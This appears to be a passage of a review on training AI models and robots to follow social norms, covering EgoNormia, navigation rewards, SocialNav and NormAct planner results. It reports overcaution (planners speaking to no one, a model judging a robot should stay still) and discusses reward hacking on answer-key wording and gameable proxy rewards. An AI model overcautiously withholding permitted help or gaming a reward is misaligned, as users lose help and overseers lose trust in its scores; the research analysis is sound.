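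Vinod and colleagues' trained model scored 14.3 points higher than the original on EgoSchema, a separate test of video understanding. They trained it on about 27,000 questions that were not about norms, almost 15 times as many as EgoNormia has. Their result shows that an answer key can work as a reward for training on first-person video, but not that EgoNormia's 1,853 questions are enough to teach a model which norm should take priority.

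### What happens when models train on similar questions

No one appears to have published a study that fine-tunes a model on EgoNormia, though Rezaei and colleagues suggest training on large sets of norms as future work. The closest experiment with images is by Jung and colleagues. In their benchmark, a model sees a scene with several people and must choose what someone standing at the camera's position should do. For example, a viewer behind home plate at a baseball game should act as the umpire, but models often choose holding the bat because the batter they see is doing so.

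The researchers set aside 73 images for training and tested models on 1,000 questions about other images. Qwen3.5, the best of the five models they trained, improved from 29.0 to 75.2 per cent on these questions, and from 17.8 to 65.4 per cent on 107 questions about images from a different source. One person who answered 200 of the 1,000 questions scored 94.5 per cent.

These gains are large, but the model may partly have learned how the test was built. In questions with three options, both wrong answers are things that other people in the picture are doing, so a model can succeed by rejecting whatever it sees someone do. The trained model got 83.3 per cent of these questions right. It got only 62.0 per cent right when there was a fourth option, an action that suits the scene but is impossible from the camera's position. It picked that impossible action 23.0 per cent of the time, up from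 6.3 per cent before training.

More first-person data does not always help. When Jung and colleagues trained the same five models on EgoIT-99K, a general set of first-person questions and answers, the models' average score on the benchmark fell from 29.9 to 18.2 per cent. Vinod and colleagues drew their training questions from the same set. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training methods, but it suggests that training a model to understand what is happening can fail to improve its choice of what to do, or even make it worse. Training can also harm unrelated skills. *EgoVITA* (2025) notes that another model lost 10.5 points on a document-reading test after training on about five million first-person samples.

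A more demanding experiment tested whether training on questions changes behaviour. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a grid world in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden norm by watching how others act and who gets sanctioned. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as a ban on leaving by a certain door, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. The researchers trained a small VLM with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, then had it act under 17 norms it had not seen in training. An episode counted as a success only if the model finished its task without breaking the norm.

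| Training questions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Which norm applies? | 3.9% |
| Which action is permitted now? | 2.0% |
| Does another agent's action break the norm? | 0.0% |
| The last two combined | 13.7% |

The models got better at the questions, but their behaviour improved little. With three episodes per norm, a 13.7 per cent success rate is seven successes out of 51, and training to choose the right norm from a list led to only two. Even these gains may not all come from training on the answer key, because the models trained to choose a norm or an action had first learned to imitate successful episodes. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a robot behave well by training it on multiple-choice questions. However, the model had only four billion parameters, and a robot in a kitchen can draw on far more prior knowledge of the norms than a model in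 an arbitrary grid world.

### Choosing is easier than inventing

An agent trained on EgoNormia learns to choose from a list of actions that someone else wrote, but a robot beside the muddy path would have to come up with the options itself. Writing good options is hard. About half of EgoNormia's questions failed when two annotators had to agree on a best action, because the annotators either disagreed or found no suitable option. A planner that wrote its own options would face the same problem without annotators to catch it.

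Scoring free-form answers against the key doesn't solve this. For open-ended questions, Vinod and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. An answer that copied option C of the hiking question but replaced going to the dry ground with "step into the mud" would score about 0.81. The answer "get onto firm ground and hold out an arm" would score about 0.14, although it is much closer to what the annotators wanted.

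A model trained on the answer key might be able to choose among a planner's proposals, but some proposals are much more misleading than others. Jung and colleagues replaced "none of the above" in the 543 EgoNormia questions with something another person in the video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 32.4 per cent, and it chose the new option more than half the time. When they used an action from an unrelated video instead, accuracy fell only to 62.6 per cent. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since it is often appropriate to join in with what someone else is doing. But a planner is likely to propose actions it can see people performing, and these misled the model most.

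### Clues in the wording

Models can sometimes find the right option from its wording alone. The risk is greater in EgoNormia because GPT-4o wrote the correct action for the scene in the video and the wrong ones for scenes it had made up. Rezaei and colleagues checked that right and wrong options had similar lengths and used similar words. They also relied on blind filtering, which seems to have worked for the actions. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right action 27.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 25.3 per cent for always choosing the same option. However, it chose the right justification 44.4 per cent of the time, so the wording of the justifications may partly reveal which one is right.

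Blind filtering shows only that a model can't guess the answers before training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for matching the answer key, however it does so, and the model could reward hack by learning subtle patterns in GPT-4o's writing that no one has noticed. A developer could check for such patterns by training a model on half the questions with the videos removed and testing it on the other half. If it did clearly better than always choosing the same option, the answers would be partly predictable from the wording.

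### One best answer

When only one answer counts as correct, training penalizes a model as much for helping in the wrong way as for walking away. In the worked example, stepping into the mud and taking another route both had an advantage of −0.71. For a robot, telling acceptable actions from unacceptable ones may matter more than finding the best one.

A developer could partly fix this problem by using the labels for sensible actions, giving 1 point for the best action, half a point for any other sensible action and nothing for the rest. If annotators had marked stepping into the mud as sensible, the advantages in the example would become about +1.22 for C, 0 for A and −1.22 for D. Training would then discourage walking off but not the less careful kind of help.

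But the labels for sensible actions may be a weak guide to what fits a particular scene. GPT-4o scored 55.9 per cent on this task without the video and 59.6 per cent with it, a much smaller difference than on the main task. Its answers seem to have depended mostly on whether an action sounded reasonable. The instructions for writing options also ruled out anything negative or harmful, so a model trained on the questions would have few examples of seriously bad behaviour. It could learn to prefer one kind of help to another without learning what a robot must never do.

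### When the test becomes training data

Training on a benchmark spoils it as a test, a problem known as contamination. A model that has seen the hiking question with its answer may get it right from memory, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a companion stuck in a snowdrift. Contamination can also happen by accident, because EgoNormia is public and its questions may end up in the training data of later models.

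The usual remedy is to hold back some of the questions for testing, but EgoNormia has an average of 1.7 questions per video, so splitting the questions at random would put many videos in both sets. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting their data by image. Developers can also contaminate a test without training on it by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best on the held-back questions. Li and colleagues guarded against this by not using their held-out norms to choose between versions.

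Newer projects separate training and testing from the start. *EgoLink* (2026), a competition that includes questions on social reasoning, provides training and validation data along with 4,030 test questions, and filters out questions that models can answer without the video. *NormAct* likewise has separate training data for NormPredictor, a small model that describes the norm at stake in a scene. New benchmarks such as *NoRA* (2026), which also covers first-person reasoning about norms, could test models trained on EgoNormia. They would be a better check than held-back EgoNormia questions, which have the same annotators and style of machine-written options as the training questions.

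### From description to instruction

Rezaei and colleagues call their benchmark descriptive, meaning it tests whether models understand norms and doesn't prescribe them. They warn against using it for prescriptive advice, or for decisions with ethical or safety implications, without extensive human oversight. They do not rule out training, but ask anyone who trains on the data to check first whether its biases suit the intended use. Using the answers as a reward makes them prescriptive in practice, because the model learns to do what the annotators chose. The videos show a range of cultures, but every annotator lived in the United States.

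The answers also describe what a person should do. The instructions for describing a scene told the model to ignore any robotic features and treat the camera wearer as human. A hiker can offer an arm to a stuck companion, but a light robot might topple over if someone pulled on it, and the companion might not want to hold on to a machine. Manso and colleagues observed that people generally expect robots to keep further away than other people would, so encouragement from a distance could be a better answer for a robot than for a friend. Before using the answer key as a reward, a developer could have annotators answer a sample of the questions again, imagining a specific robot in place of the camera wearer. The developer could then use the changed answers to identify which norms the robot should not copy from people.

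## What has training achieved in robot navigation?

Navigation among people is the most developed case of training on social judgement, partly because the actions are simple. A wheeled robot chooses only a forward speed and a turning rate. A few people driving robots around a campus can record many encounters with passers-by, and researchers can simulate dangerous ones. They can also measure some of what makes an encounter go well, such as how close the robot came, how fast it was moving and whether it gave way.

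### Copying human drivers

SCAND, the Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset, contains 8.7 hours of driving over 25 miles of a busy university campus in Texas. Four people steered a wheeled robot and a legged one. Nobody labelled the driving as appropriate or inappropriate, so the drivers' judgement shows only in the paths they chose.

In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to imitate these drivers and compared it with ordinary planners, which look for a short path clear of obstacles. They called a path socially compliant if it stayed close to the driver's path, and measured closeness by the Hausdorff distance between the two paths $A$ and $B$:

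$$d = \max\left\{\max_{p\in A}\min_{q\in B}\lVert p-q\rVert,\; \max_{q\in B}\min_{p\in A}\lVert p-q\rVert\right\}$$

This is the distance from one path to the point on the other that strays furthest from it. The measure can be unfair because the distance may be large even when both paths are polite, for example if the driver passed a pedestrian on the left and the planner chose the right. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a demonstration may not be the only acceptable behaviour.

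A standard planner called move_base, which ignores social factors, stayed within about a metre of the driver's path in roughly 80 per cent of situations. Three planners with built-in social costs did no better. But in about 5 per cent of situations the planners strayed more than three metres from the driver's path, for example when the robot had to approach a queue slowly and expect people to make room. Social training therefore has little to add in most situations, and an average over all of them can hide the cases where it matters.

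The imitation policy followed the drivers more closely than move_base did on held-out SCAND data, but it got much worse on new encounters staged in a laboratory. Raj and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that uses move_base by default and switches to the imitation policy when a classifier predicts that move_base would depart from what a driver would do.

Ten people then met the robots in each situation, with five encounters per method. After each encounter, they answered questions such as whether the robot had kept a safe and comfortable distance. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

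| Robot and situation | move_base | Imitation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, head-on approach | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged, head-on approach | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

Across the six rows, the hybrid averages 3.83, move_base 3.41 and imitation 3.17. Pure imitation did worse than move_base, a planner with no social training, partly because it sometimes got lost or had to be stopped before it hit someone. Demonstrations helped when the robot used them only in situations its ordinary planner handled badly.

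### Writing the social cost by hand

A developer can instead write down what the robot should avoid. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, turned Edward Hall's zones of personal space into a reward. The cost of being at distance $d$ from a person is a sum of four bell curves, one for each zone:

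$$\phi(d) = \sum_{k} A_k \exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the typical distance of zone $k$, $\sigma_k$ is its spread and $A_k$ is its weight, which falls from 0.5 for the intimate zone to 0.05 for the public one. With the published values, the cost is about 0.41 at half a metre, 0.22 at one metre and 0.06 at two metres. The costs from different people add up, so a point between two people standing together has a higher cost than a point at the same distance from one person. The zones are circles because circles worked better in training than shapes that depend on which way a person is facing, but people may still care which side a robot approaches from.

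At each step, the system computes $C_t$, a weighted average of these costs over the area around the robot. The social reward is $-15(C_t - C_{t-1})$, so the robot loses reward as it moves into people's space and gains reward as it moves out. It also earns reward for progress, earns 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for a collision.

Soualhi and colleagues reward the change in cost because this can give a less noisy learning signal than the cost itself, but the choice has a side effect. Added up over a journey of $T$ steps, the changes cancel:

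$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -15\,(C_t - C_{t-1}) = -15\,(C_T - C_0)$$

A robot that brushes past someone loses reward as it approaches and regains it as it moves away. If every step counted equally, it would earn the same social reward as a robot that kept well clear, provided both started and finished equally far from people. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, so some deterrent remains, but its strength depends on how steeply the developer discounts later rewards.

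In simulated crowds of 15, the reward consistently improved measures of personal space and smoothness, and the robots navigated about as well as those trained with other rewards. The simulated people followed a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, and no real person judged the result.

### Learning the score from people's answers

The third source of training signal is a reward model trained on people's judgements. For *HALO*, Seneviratne and colleagues collected yes-or-no answers about what a robot could safely do in about 107,000 frames from SCAND. SCAND contains almost only good driving, so they added 33,000 frames of their own, mostly from short drives that would have ended badly if the robot had continued.

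*HALO* tested a policy trained with its learned reward on a real robot in three places, with ten runs in each. The robot reached the goal in 80, 90 and 80 per cent of runs. With a handwritten reward, the same reinforcement learning method succeeded in 50, 10 and 0 per cent. A classical planner did as well or better in the two outdoor places (80 and 100 per cent) but failed every time in a hallway with glass walls, which its laser sensor could not detect. Much of *HALO*'s advantage over the planner in the hallway comes from detecting the glass, which has little to do with social appropriateness. Results with the learned reward also depended heavily on the training method. With a different one, success fell to 10, 70 and 10 per cent.

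The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, lost sight of it and turned back into it. Seneviratne and colleagues also measured the average distance between the robot's paths and a human driver's, which was smaller with *HALO* than with the handwritten reward. But they included failed runs in the average, so it partly repeats the success rate. They didn't ask passers-by what they thought.

Some systems described as learning from preferences involve no human preferences. In *SPLC*, a method for robots moving through crowds, a program compares two clips and labels one as better. If only one clip has a collision, it picks the other. Otherwise, it picks the clip with more progress towards the goal and gives it a target probability of 0.7. Time spent dangerously close to pedestrians can shift that probability by only about 0.08, which is never enough to reverse the choice, even when the robot gained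 only a few extra centimetres by crowding people.

The researchers compared these labels with human ones in 500 simulated trials. With three reinforcement learning methods, *SPLC* reached the goal in 94.6, 95.4 and 90.6 per cent of trials, against 93.2, 82.6 and 62.2 per cent for a reward learned from human-labelled preferences. They attribute the difference to the subjectivity of human annotators. But they measured success, collisions and time, which are close to what the program was written to prefer. If people had preferred a slower robot that kept its distance, their preference would have counted as an error in this test. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) also replaces human labellers, using formulas based on Tversky and Kahneman's findings about how people weigh risks.

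Written reference answers cause a related problem. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a VLM to say what a robot should do, and scores its answers by their similarity to a reference text. The paper notes that it is often unclear whether the reference or the model's answer is more appropriate.

SN26, the learned score for whole journeys, is based on human ratings, although only 182 of the 4,427 original journeys were real. To let it account for the robot's task, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues had a language model convert each task description into numbers for qualities such as urgency and risk. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, SN26 gave the slowest journeys scores near zero. When the robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus, SN26 penalised high speed and required more room around people for a good score. These results come from a few constructed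 scenes, and removing the urgency information from SN26 barely changed its overall error.

### SocialNav

The largest system of this kind is described by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*. It combines a VLM of three billion parameters, which interprets the scene, with a smaller module that turns the VLM's internal representation into the robot's next five waypoints. Its training data has about seven million samples:

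| Data | Samples |
|---|---|
| Paths reconstructed from internet videos of people walking through cities | 2.0 million |
| Paths through simulated scenes | 1.7 million |
| Paths driven by real robots, including SCAND | 340,000 |
| Images in which people outlined where pedestrians may walk | 1.2 million |
| Written reasoning about navigation, produced by a larger VLM | 825,000 |
| General questions about images | 1.0 million |

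Training has three stages. In the first, the whole model trains on all the data except the real-robot paths. In the second, Guo and colleagues freeze the VLM and train the waypoint module to imitate the real robots. In both stages, the model learns movement by imitation.

The third stage, SAFE-GRPO, is reinforcement learning in a simulated city. The waypoint module normally uses a fixed series of steps to turn random noise into a path. SAFE-GRPO adds more randomness during these steps, so the same view produces several different paths, then makes the better-scoring paths more likely, much as GRPO did with multiple-choice answers. The VLM stays frozen, so this stage changes how the robot moves but not how it interprets the scene.

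The main part of the reward depends on a map that divides the ground into permitted and forbidden areas. Pavements, crossings and plazas are permitted, while traffic lanes, cycle lanes, lawns and flower beds are forbidden. If $\bar d_{\text{robot}}$ is the path's average distance from the nearest forbidden area and $\bar d_{\text{expert}}$ is the same average for an expert path, the social reward is

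$$R_{\text{social}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(\bar d_{\text{robot}}-\bar d_{\text{expert}})/0.5}}$$

The expert is a program that finds the shortest route along centrelines that people drew on the map. A path that stays as far from forbidden areas as the expert's path gets a reward of 1. With distances measured in metres, a path half a metre further away gets about 1.46, and one half a metre closer gets 0.54. A path can also get three smaller rewards, for resembling the expert's path, taking even steps and covering ground.

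This reward trains the robot to stay in the middle of the pavement, which is a social norm. But it doesn't measure how close the robot comes to a person, so a robot could earn the maximum reward while forcing someone off the pavement.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on 180 simulated journeys across nine new scenes. They report the percentages of distance and time that the robot spent in permitted areas, counting a failed journey as 0. The table's last column divides the distance percentage by the success rate, which gives the share of distance in permitted areas on successful journeys alone. All figures are percentages.

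| Training | Success | Distance score | Time score | Distance score, successful journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-robot paths only | 65.0 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 89 |
| Plus internet video | 76.7 | 62.9 | 64.6 | 82 |
| Plus simulated paths | 82.2 | 69.8 | 68.2 | 85 |
| Plus outlined areas, reasoning and questions | 84.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 93 |
| Plus SAFE-GRPO (the full system) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 96 |
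| Full system without the social reward | 84.7 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 72 |
| SAFE-GRPO without outlined areas, reasoning and questions | 80.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 85 |
| CityWalker, an earlier system | 47.8 | 36.1 | 36.6 | 76 |

SocialNav's compliance scores are more than double CityWalker's, but much of that gap arises because SocialNav reaches the goal more often. If CityWalker had succeeded as often as SocialNav and stayed in permitted areas as much as it did on its successful journeys, its distance score would have been about 65.

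Most of SocialNav's improvement came before reinforcement learning. Adding the outlined areas, written reasoning and general questions raised the distance score by 8.4 points, while reinforcement learning with SAFE-GRPO added 4.3. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score when training did not include the information on where people may walk.

Removing the social reward lowered the distance score by 21 points, to well below the system's score without reinforcement learning. The remaining rewards evidently taught the robot to take shortcuts across forbidden ground. Much of the social reward's effect is therefore to prevent harm that the other rewards would cause, so the 4.3 points are a better measure than the 21 of the benefit of the whole reinforcement learning stage.

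The outlined images, annotated maps and recorded paths reflect human judgement, but nobody rated the robot's behaviour. The scores also leave out much of what people would mind. A journey counts as successful with up to two collisions, so a robot could hit two pedestrians and still score 100 for compliance. Indoors, the guidelines permit every area without an obstacle, so in the two office scenes a robot could walk between two people in conversation without lowering its score. Guo and colleagues describe the reward as handcrafted and suggest extending it to a wider range of human conventions.

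In real-world trials at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, SocialNav reached its goal in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 37 for CityWalker. The trials measured only whether the robot reached its goal.

### Making a robot look more competent

*SocialNav* measures where the robot goes, whereas *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) uses people's opinions of a robot. The study used a dataset in which 60 people followed a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. The simulation paused at random moments so they could rate how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. This gave 2,964 samples, each covering the eight seconds before a rating. Diehl and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low.

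Their model is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. The researchers drew the arrows themselves and learned the probabilities from the data. In their diagram, perceived competence depends on the robot's initial angle to the goal, how much it turns in total, its pattern of turning, and its pattern of moving towards or away from the goal. They sorted the initial angles and the total amounts of turning into four ranges each, the turning patterns into 11 typical curves, and the patterns of moving towards or away from the goal into 10.

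The model correctly predicted whether a rating was high or low 83.5 per cent of the time for people who were not in its training data, compared with 81.4 per cent for the best earlier model. The difference is small given how much accuracy varied from person to person, but the model has the advantage that it can suggest what to change.

If the robot is turning on the spot and the model predicts a low rating, a search tries the smallest changes first, moving one variable at a time to a neighbouring value. It stops when it finds behaviour with more than a 90 per cent predicted chance of a high rating. The search ignores any combination that appears five times or fewer in the data, which matters because most of the 1,760 possible combinations of the four variables are rare or missing.

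To test the suggestions, Diehl and colleagues showed online raters overhead videos of the original behaviour and the suggested alternative. Each of the two phases had ten scenes and 40 raters. The raters guessed how competent the person following the robot would think it was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The first phase covered cases where the model had correctly predicted a low rating from the follower. The average rating rose from 1.96 for the original behaviour to 3.59 for the alternative. The second phase covered cases where the model had predicted a low rating but the follower had given a high one. The average rating still rose, from 2.69 to 3.42.

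These are large improvements in what people reported, but they don't show that the causal model was necessary. The alternatives tended to send the robot more directly towards its goal, and the study did not compare them with a simple rule that does the same. The model also leaves out walls and other pedestrians, and one of the 20 alternatives sent the robot towards a wall. Competence also differs from courtesy, since a robot that heads straight for its goal may look competent to its follower but rude to people in its way.

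The alternatives existed only as edited videos. No policy learned to produce them, and the follower in each video moved exactly as in the original, even when the robot pulled ahead. In the second phase, the online raters also disagreed with the people who had followed the robot. *Point of View* (2026) studies how a rater's perspective affects such judgements.

### Better scores and better ratings

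Only two of the systems described here improved people's ratings of a robot. The others improved proxies.

| System | What improved | Who judged the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues' hybrid planner | Ratings of comfort, avoidance and clarity | People who met the robot |
| Diehl and colleagues' causal model | Ratings of competence | People watching edited videos |
| Soualhi and colleagues' reward | Personal space and smoothness | Nobody |
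| *HALO* | Success and similarity to a human driver | Nobody |
| *SPLC* | Success and collisions | Nobody |
| *SocialNav* | Success and time in permitted areas | Nobody |

The value of the proxy results depends on how well each proxy tracks people's opinions. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 encounters with a real robot and had 70 people rate animations of the encounters for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. They compared the ratings with 11 common metrics.

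Sorting the encounters into two groups using all 11 metrics produced groups that matched those based on human ratings no better than chance. The best subset of metrics produced a fairly good match, but it was chosen from 2,047 combinations tried on only 24 encounters, so the match was probably partly luck.

Average distance to the nearest person and time spent in people's intimate space tracked every rating except smoothness, which supports basing rewards on personal space. "Social work", a more elaborate metric that treats people as exerting forces on one another, didn't track any of the ratings. Only the time taken to reach the goal predicted smoothness, even though the total amount of turning was also tested. None of the metrics measured sudden acceleration, which might predict smoothness better.

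The ratings behind SN26 suggest that keeping farther from people improves a robot's score only up to a point. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues found almost no linear correlation between a journey's score and the robot's smallest distance from a person (0.009), but a moderate rank correlation (0.397). This would fit a score that rises a lot when the robot moves from half a metre to one metre away, but hardly changes when it moves from four metres to five. The cost function that Soualhi and colleagues wrote flattens similarly with distance.

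## Does an agent that judges well also act well?

A question about a norm identifies the issue a model has to judge, such as whether a robot should put a mop back after using it. A planner instructed to clean the floor has to identify that issue itself. While working out how to clean the floor, it has to recognize that someone will later look for the mop in its usual place, and add the step of putting it back, which the instruction doesn't mention.

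A high score on a benchmark of judgements may therefore be weak evidence about an agent's plans. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a similar gap in models that reason about other people's beliefs. A model may lack the ability, it may use the ability only when a question calls for it, or it may represent the situation correctly without this affecting its choice of action. Training on more labelled judgements could help a model that lacks the ability, but might do little for one that already answers correctly when asked.

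### Two ways to reach the same goal

*NormAct* (June 2026) tests plans rather than answers. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven kinds of task, such as crossing a road, collecting a parcel from a busy counter or washing one's hands. In every scene, the planner can reach its goal whether it follows a norm or breaks it, and the instruction mentions only the goal. The researchers checked that each scene has at least one plan that achieves the goal and follows the norm.

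The planner receives a first-person image of the scene and a copy with each object numbered. It chooses from 18 high-level actions, such as taking an object, speaking to someone or waiting. It can plan up to three times, with a new view after each attempt. Only the actions count towards the score, so a planner that writes about being considerate but then jumps the queue gets no credit for following the norm.

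In one kind of scene, the robot is told, "The floor is a bit dirty. Take a mop and clean it." It reaches the goal if it takes the mop and then mops the floor, but it follows the norm only if the mop is back in its original place at the end. In 150 trials of this task across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the planners cleaned the floor 62.7 per cent of the time and never put the mop back.

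The researchers then repeated the same scenes with hints. When the hint named only a broad category of norm, the planners returned the mop in 10.7 per cent of trials. This rose to 50.0 per cent when the hint stated that people should put things back where they found them. The planners could evidently return the mop, but they usually didn't unless the instruction mentioned it.

The way a trial ends may explain part of this. After each attempt, the planner decides whether it has completed the task, and a clean floor is good evidence that it has. A robot that would never return the mop therefore gets the same score as one that would return it before starting its next job.

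Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. The most common result, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach the goal by breaking the norm. The pattern was similar across all eleven tasks. The table shows how hints changed the results, as percentages of all trials.

| Hint | Norm followed | Goal reached and norm followed | Failed by missing the norm | Failed by trading goal against norm |
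|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
| Category of norm | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| Specific rule | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

A category hint can be as vague as "Please follow traffic rules", so the planner still has to infer the specific rule. Such hints raised norm compliance by 19 points, so the planners must have been able to infer many of the rules that they broke when given no hint. But when the instruction stated the norm outright, they still broke it in more than a third of trials, so a lack of prompting is only part of the problem.

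### From missing the norm to mishandling it

GPT-4o-mini produced the last two columns of the table by assigning one cause to each failed trial. Other possible causes included misreading the scene and failing to turn a hint into the right action. As the hints became more specific, planners missed the norm less often but more often sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the reverse. Some increase is expected, because a planner has to notice a norm before it can weigh it against the goal.

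The labels are rough. One researcher checked 120 of them with the model's answers visible and agreed with 97. GPT-4o-mini was also given each planner's instructions, including any hint, so it may have been less likely to conclude that a planner had missed a rule stated in those instructions.

The scores for individual tasks show the trade-off more directly. In one task, the robot is lost and has to ask for directions to a place to eat. Some of the people nearby are talking to each other and someone else is free. Telling the planners not to interrupt a conversation raised compliance from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which they both asked someone and interrupted nobody fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent. The planners given this instruction seem to have complied in half of all trials by speaking to no one.

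Fang and colleagues found the same excessive caution when models only judged actions. In one of their scenes, a couple in marriage counselling have quarrelled and fallen silent. GPT-5.5 judged that the counselling robot should keep still, while annotators approved of it offering the couple water or getting tissues ready.

On other tasks, the rule made little difference. Telling the planners to use the crosswalk raised compliance only from 37.3 to 38.7 per cent. The controls may explain this more than the norm does. The robot walks by naming an object to walk to, so a planner given the rule must also find an object that leads it over the crossing.

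Norm compliance alone is a misleading measure of good behaviour. When the robot was thirsty at a friend's house and had been told not to touch other people's things, the planners complied in every trial but asked for a drink in only 59.3 per cent of them. The share of trials in which they did both is a better measure.

### Training a small model to supply the hint

A robot's owner can't state the relevant norm with every request, so the researchers trained NormPredictor, a VLM with two billion parameters, to state it instead. An image generator produced 1,100 first-person pictures, 100 for each kind of task. Given the norm, GPT-5.4 wrote two sentences about each picture, describing the scene and what the norm required. After people screened these descriptions, the researchers fine-tuned NormPredictor to write them from the picture alone.

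In the test, NormPredictor takes a new scene and the goal and writes a description, which is added to the planner's instructions. The planner doesn't change. The researchers tried this only with Gemini 3 Pro and compared it with other kinds of hint. All figures are percentages.

| Hint | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Category of norm | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
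| Specific rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Scene description written by people | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| NormPredictor | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Five general norms from NormBank | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |

NormPredictor more than doubled compliance, from 21.6 to 50.2 per cent. On the stricter measure it came close to the human-written descriptions (46.0 against 50.2 per cent). It did only slightly better than the category hint, a single sentence such as the reminder about traffic rules, but it has the advantage that nobody has to choose the sentence.

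NormPredictor's training pictures covered the same eleven tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show that it can find a norm it wasn't trained on. It may have learned only to recognise eleven situations. In *NormAct*, the norm can be predicted even from the goal, because every scene about cleaning the floor also involves returning the mop. When the researchers gave NormPredictor only the goal and not the picture, Gemini, using the resulting hints, still followed the norm in 36.7 per cent of trials, well above the figure without a hint. But it achieved both the goal and the norm in only 15.8 per cent, less than without a hint. Hints written without sight of the scene apparently made Gemini follow norms at the expense of its task.

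A correct statement of the norm did not guarantee a good plan. One of the researchers checked whether each of NormPredictor's hints identified the right norm, and 67.3 per cent did. In one task, a friend asks the robot to find a ball that is in someone else's bedroom, and the robot should say where it is without going in. NormPredictor's hints were right in 94 per cent of these scenes, but Gemini found an acceptable way to help in only 16 per cent. In the scenes about the drink, only 40 per cent of the hints were right, but Gemini succeeded in 64 per cent. Across the eleven tasks, the correlation between the accuracy of the hints and Gemini's success is only about 0.22, though eleven points are too few for a precise estimate and some tasks are harder to carry out than others.

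The descriptions written by people are harder to interpret. They mention facts such as a marked crossing between the robot and its destination, and are supposed to leave out the norm itself. The researchers conclude that planners have more trouble picking out the relevant parts of a scene than knowing the norms. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm was at stake and chose facts to fit it. Some descriptions nearly state the norm, such as the one for the bedroom, which tells the planner to consider whether to go in even though the door is open. So better vision alone would probably not raise compliance to 67.1 per cent.

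### Why retrieved norms helped so little

Giving Gemini five norms from NormBank, the collection of norms tied to places, raised compliance by only three points. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's main score by more than nine points in NormThinker, the method that Rezaei and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions. Both experiments are described as using retrieval, but they differ in almost every other way, so the results don't contradict each other.

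NormThinker retrieved solved cases, whereas a NormBank entry is a general statement that some behaviour is expected, normal or taboo in a certain setting. The search used the instruction, the visible objects and the location, none of which includes the missing norm. A search about a dirty floor might find norms about cleaning floors but none about returning mops. The researchers didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may not have given the planner anything useful to apply.

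The tasks also differ. In a multiple-choice question, a retrieved case only has to help the model recognise the best action in a list, whereas the planner in *NormAct* has to identify that a norm applies and then produce a sequence of actions that follows it.

Finally, part of NormThinker's gain may have come from showing the model what kind of answer the annotators preferred. General norms don't help in this way when a program scores a plan by its effects.

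Strong models may also know most general norms already, which would explain why the written guidelines from Fang and colleagues didn't help GPT-5.5. A fairer comparison would be to show the planner similar scenes and plans that succeeded in them.

### Asking the same model both ways

The clearest test of the gap between judging and acting would give a model the same scene twice, once with a question about what is appropriate and once with a task to carry out. *NormAct* doesn't include the question. Two of its planners, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 71 on the main measure of *RobotEQ*, where they judged whether actions were appropriate. But the scenes were different, and random guessing would score about 50 on that measure, so the 71 can't be compared directly with the 24.7.

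*SafetyALFRED* (2026) comes closer, though it covers household hazards and not social norms. Models that identified hazards well in still images often overlooked them while planning a task. *SafetyALFRED* suggests that models pay less attention to their surroundings when they concentrate on the goal. When a separate model looked for hazards and reported them to the planner, Qwen3-VL-32B dealt with misused appliances in 71.1 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. NormPredictor and Gemini divide the work in the same way, and this arrangement has the same weakness. In one setting, the separate model identified 57.2 per cent of hazards but the planner dealt with only 32.5 per cent.

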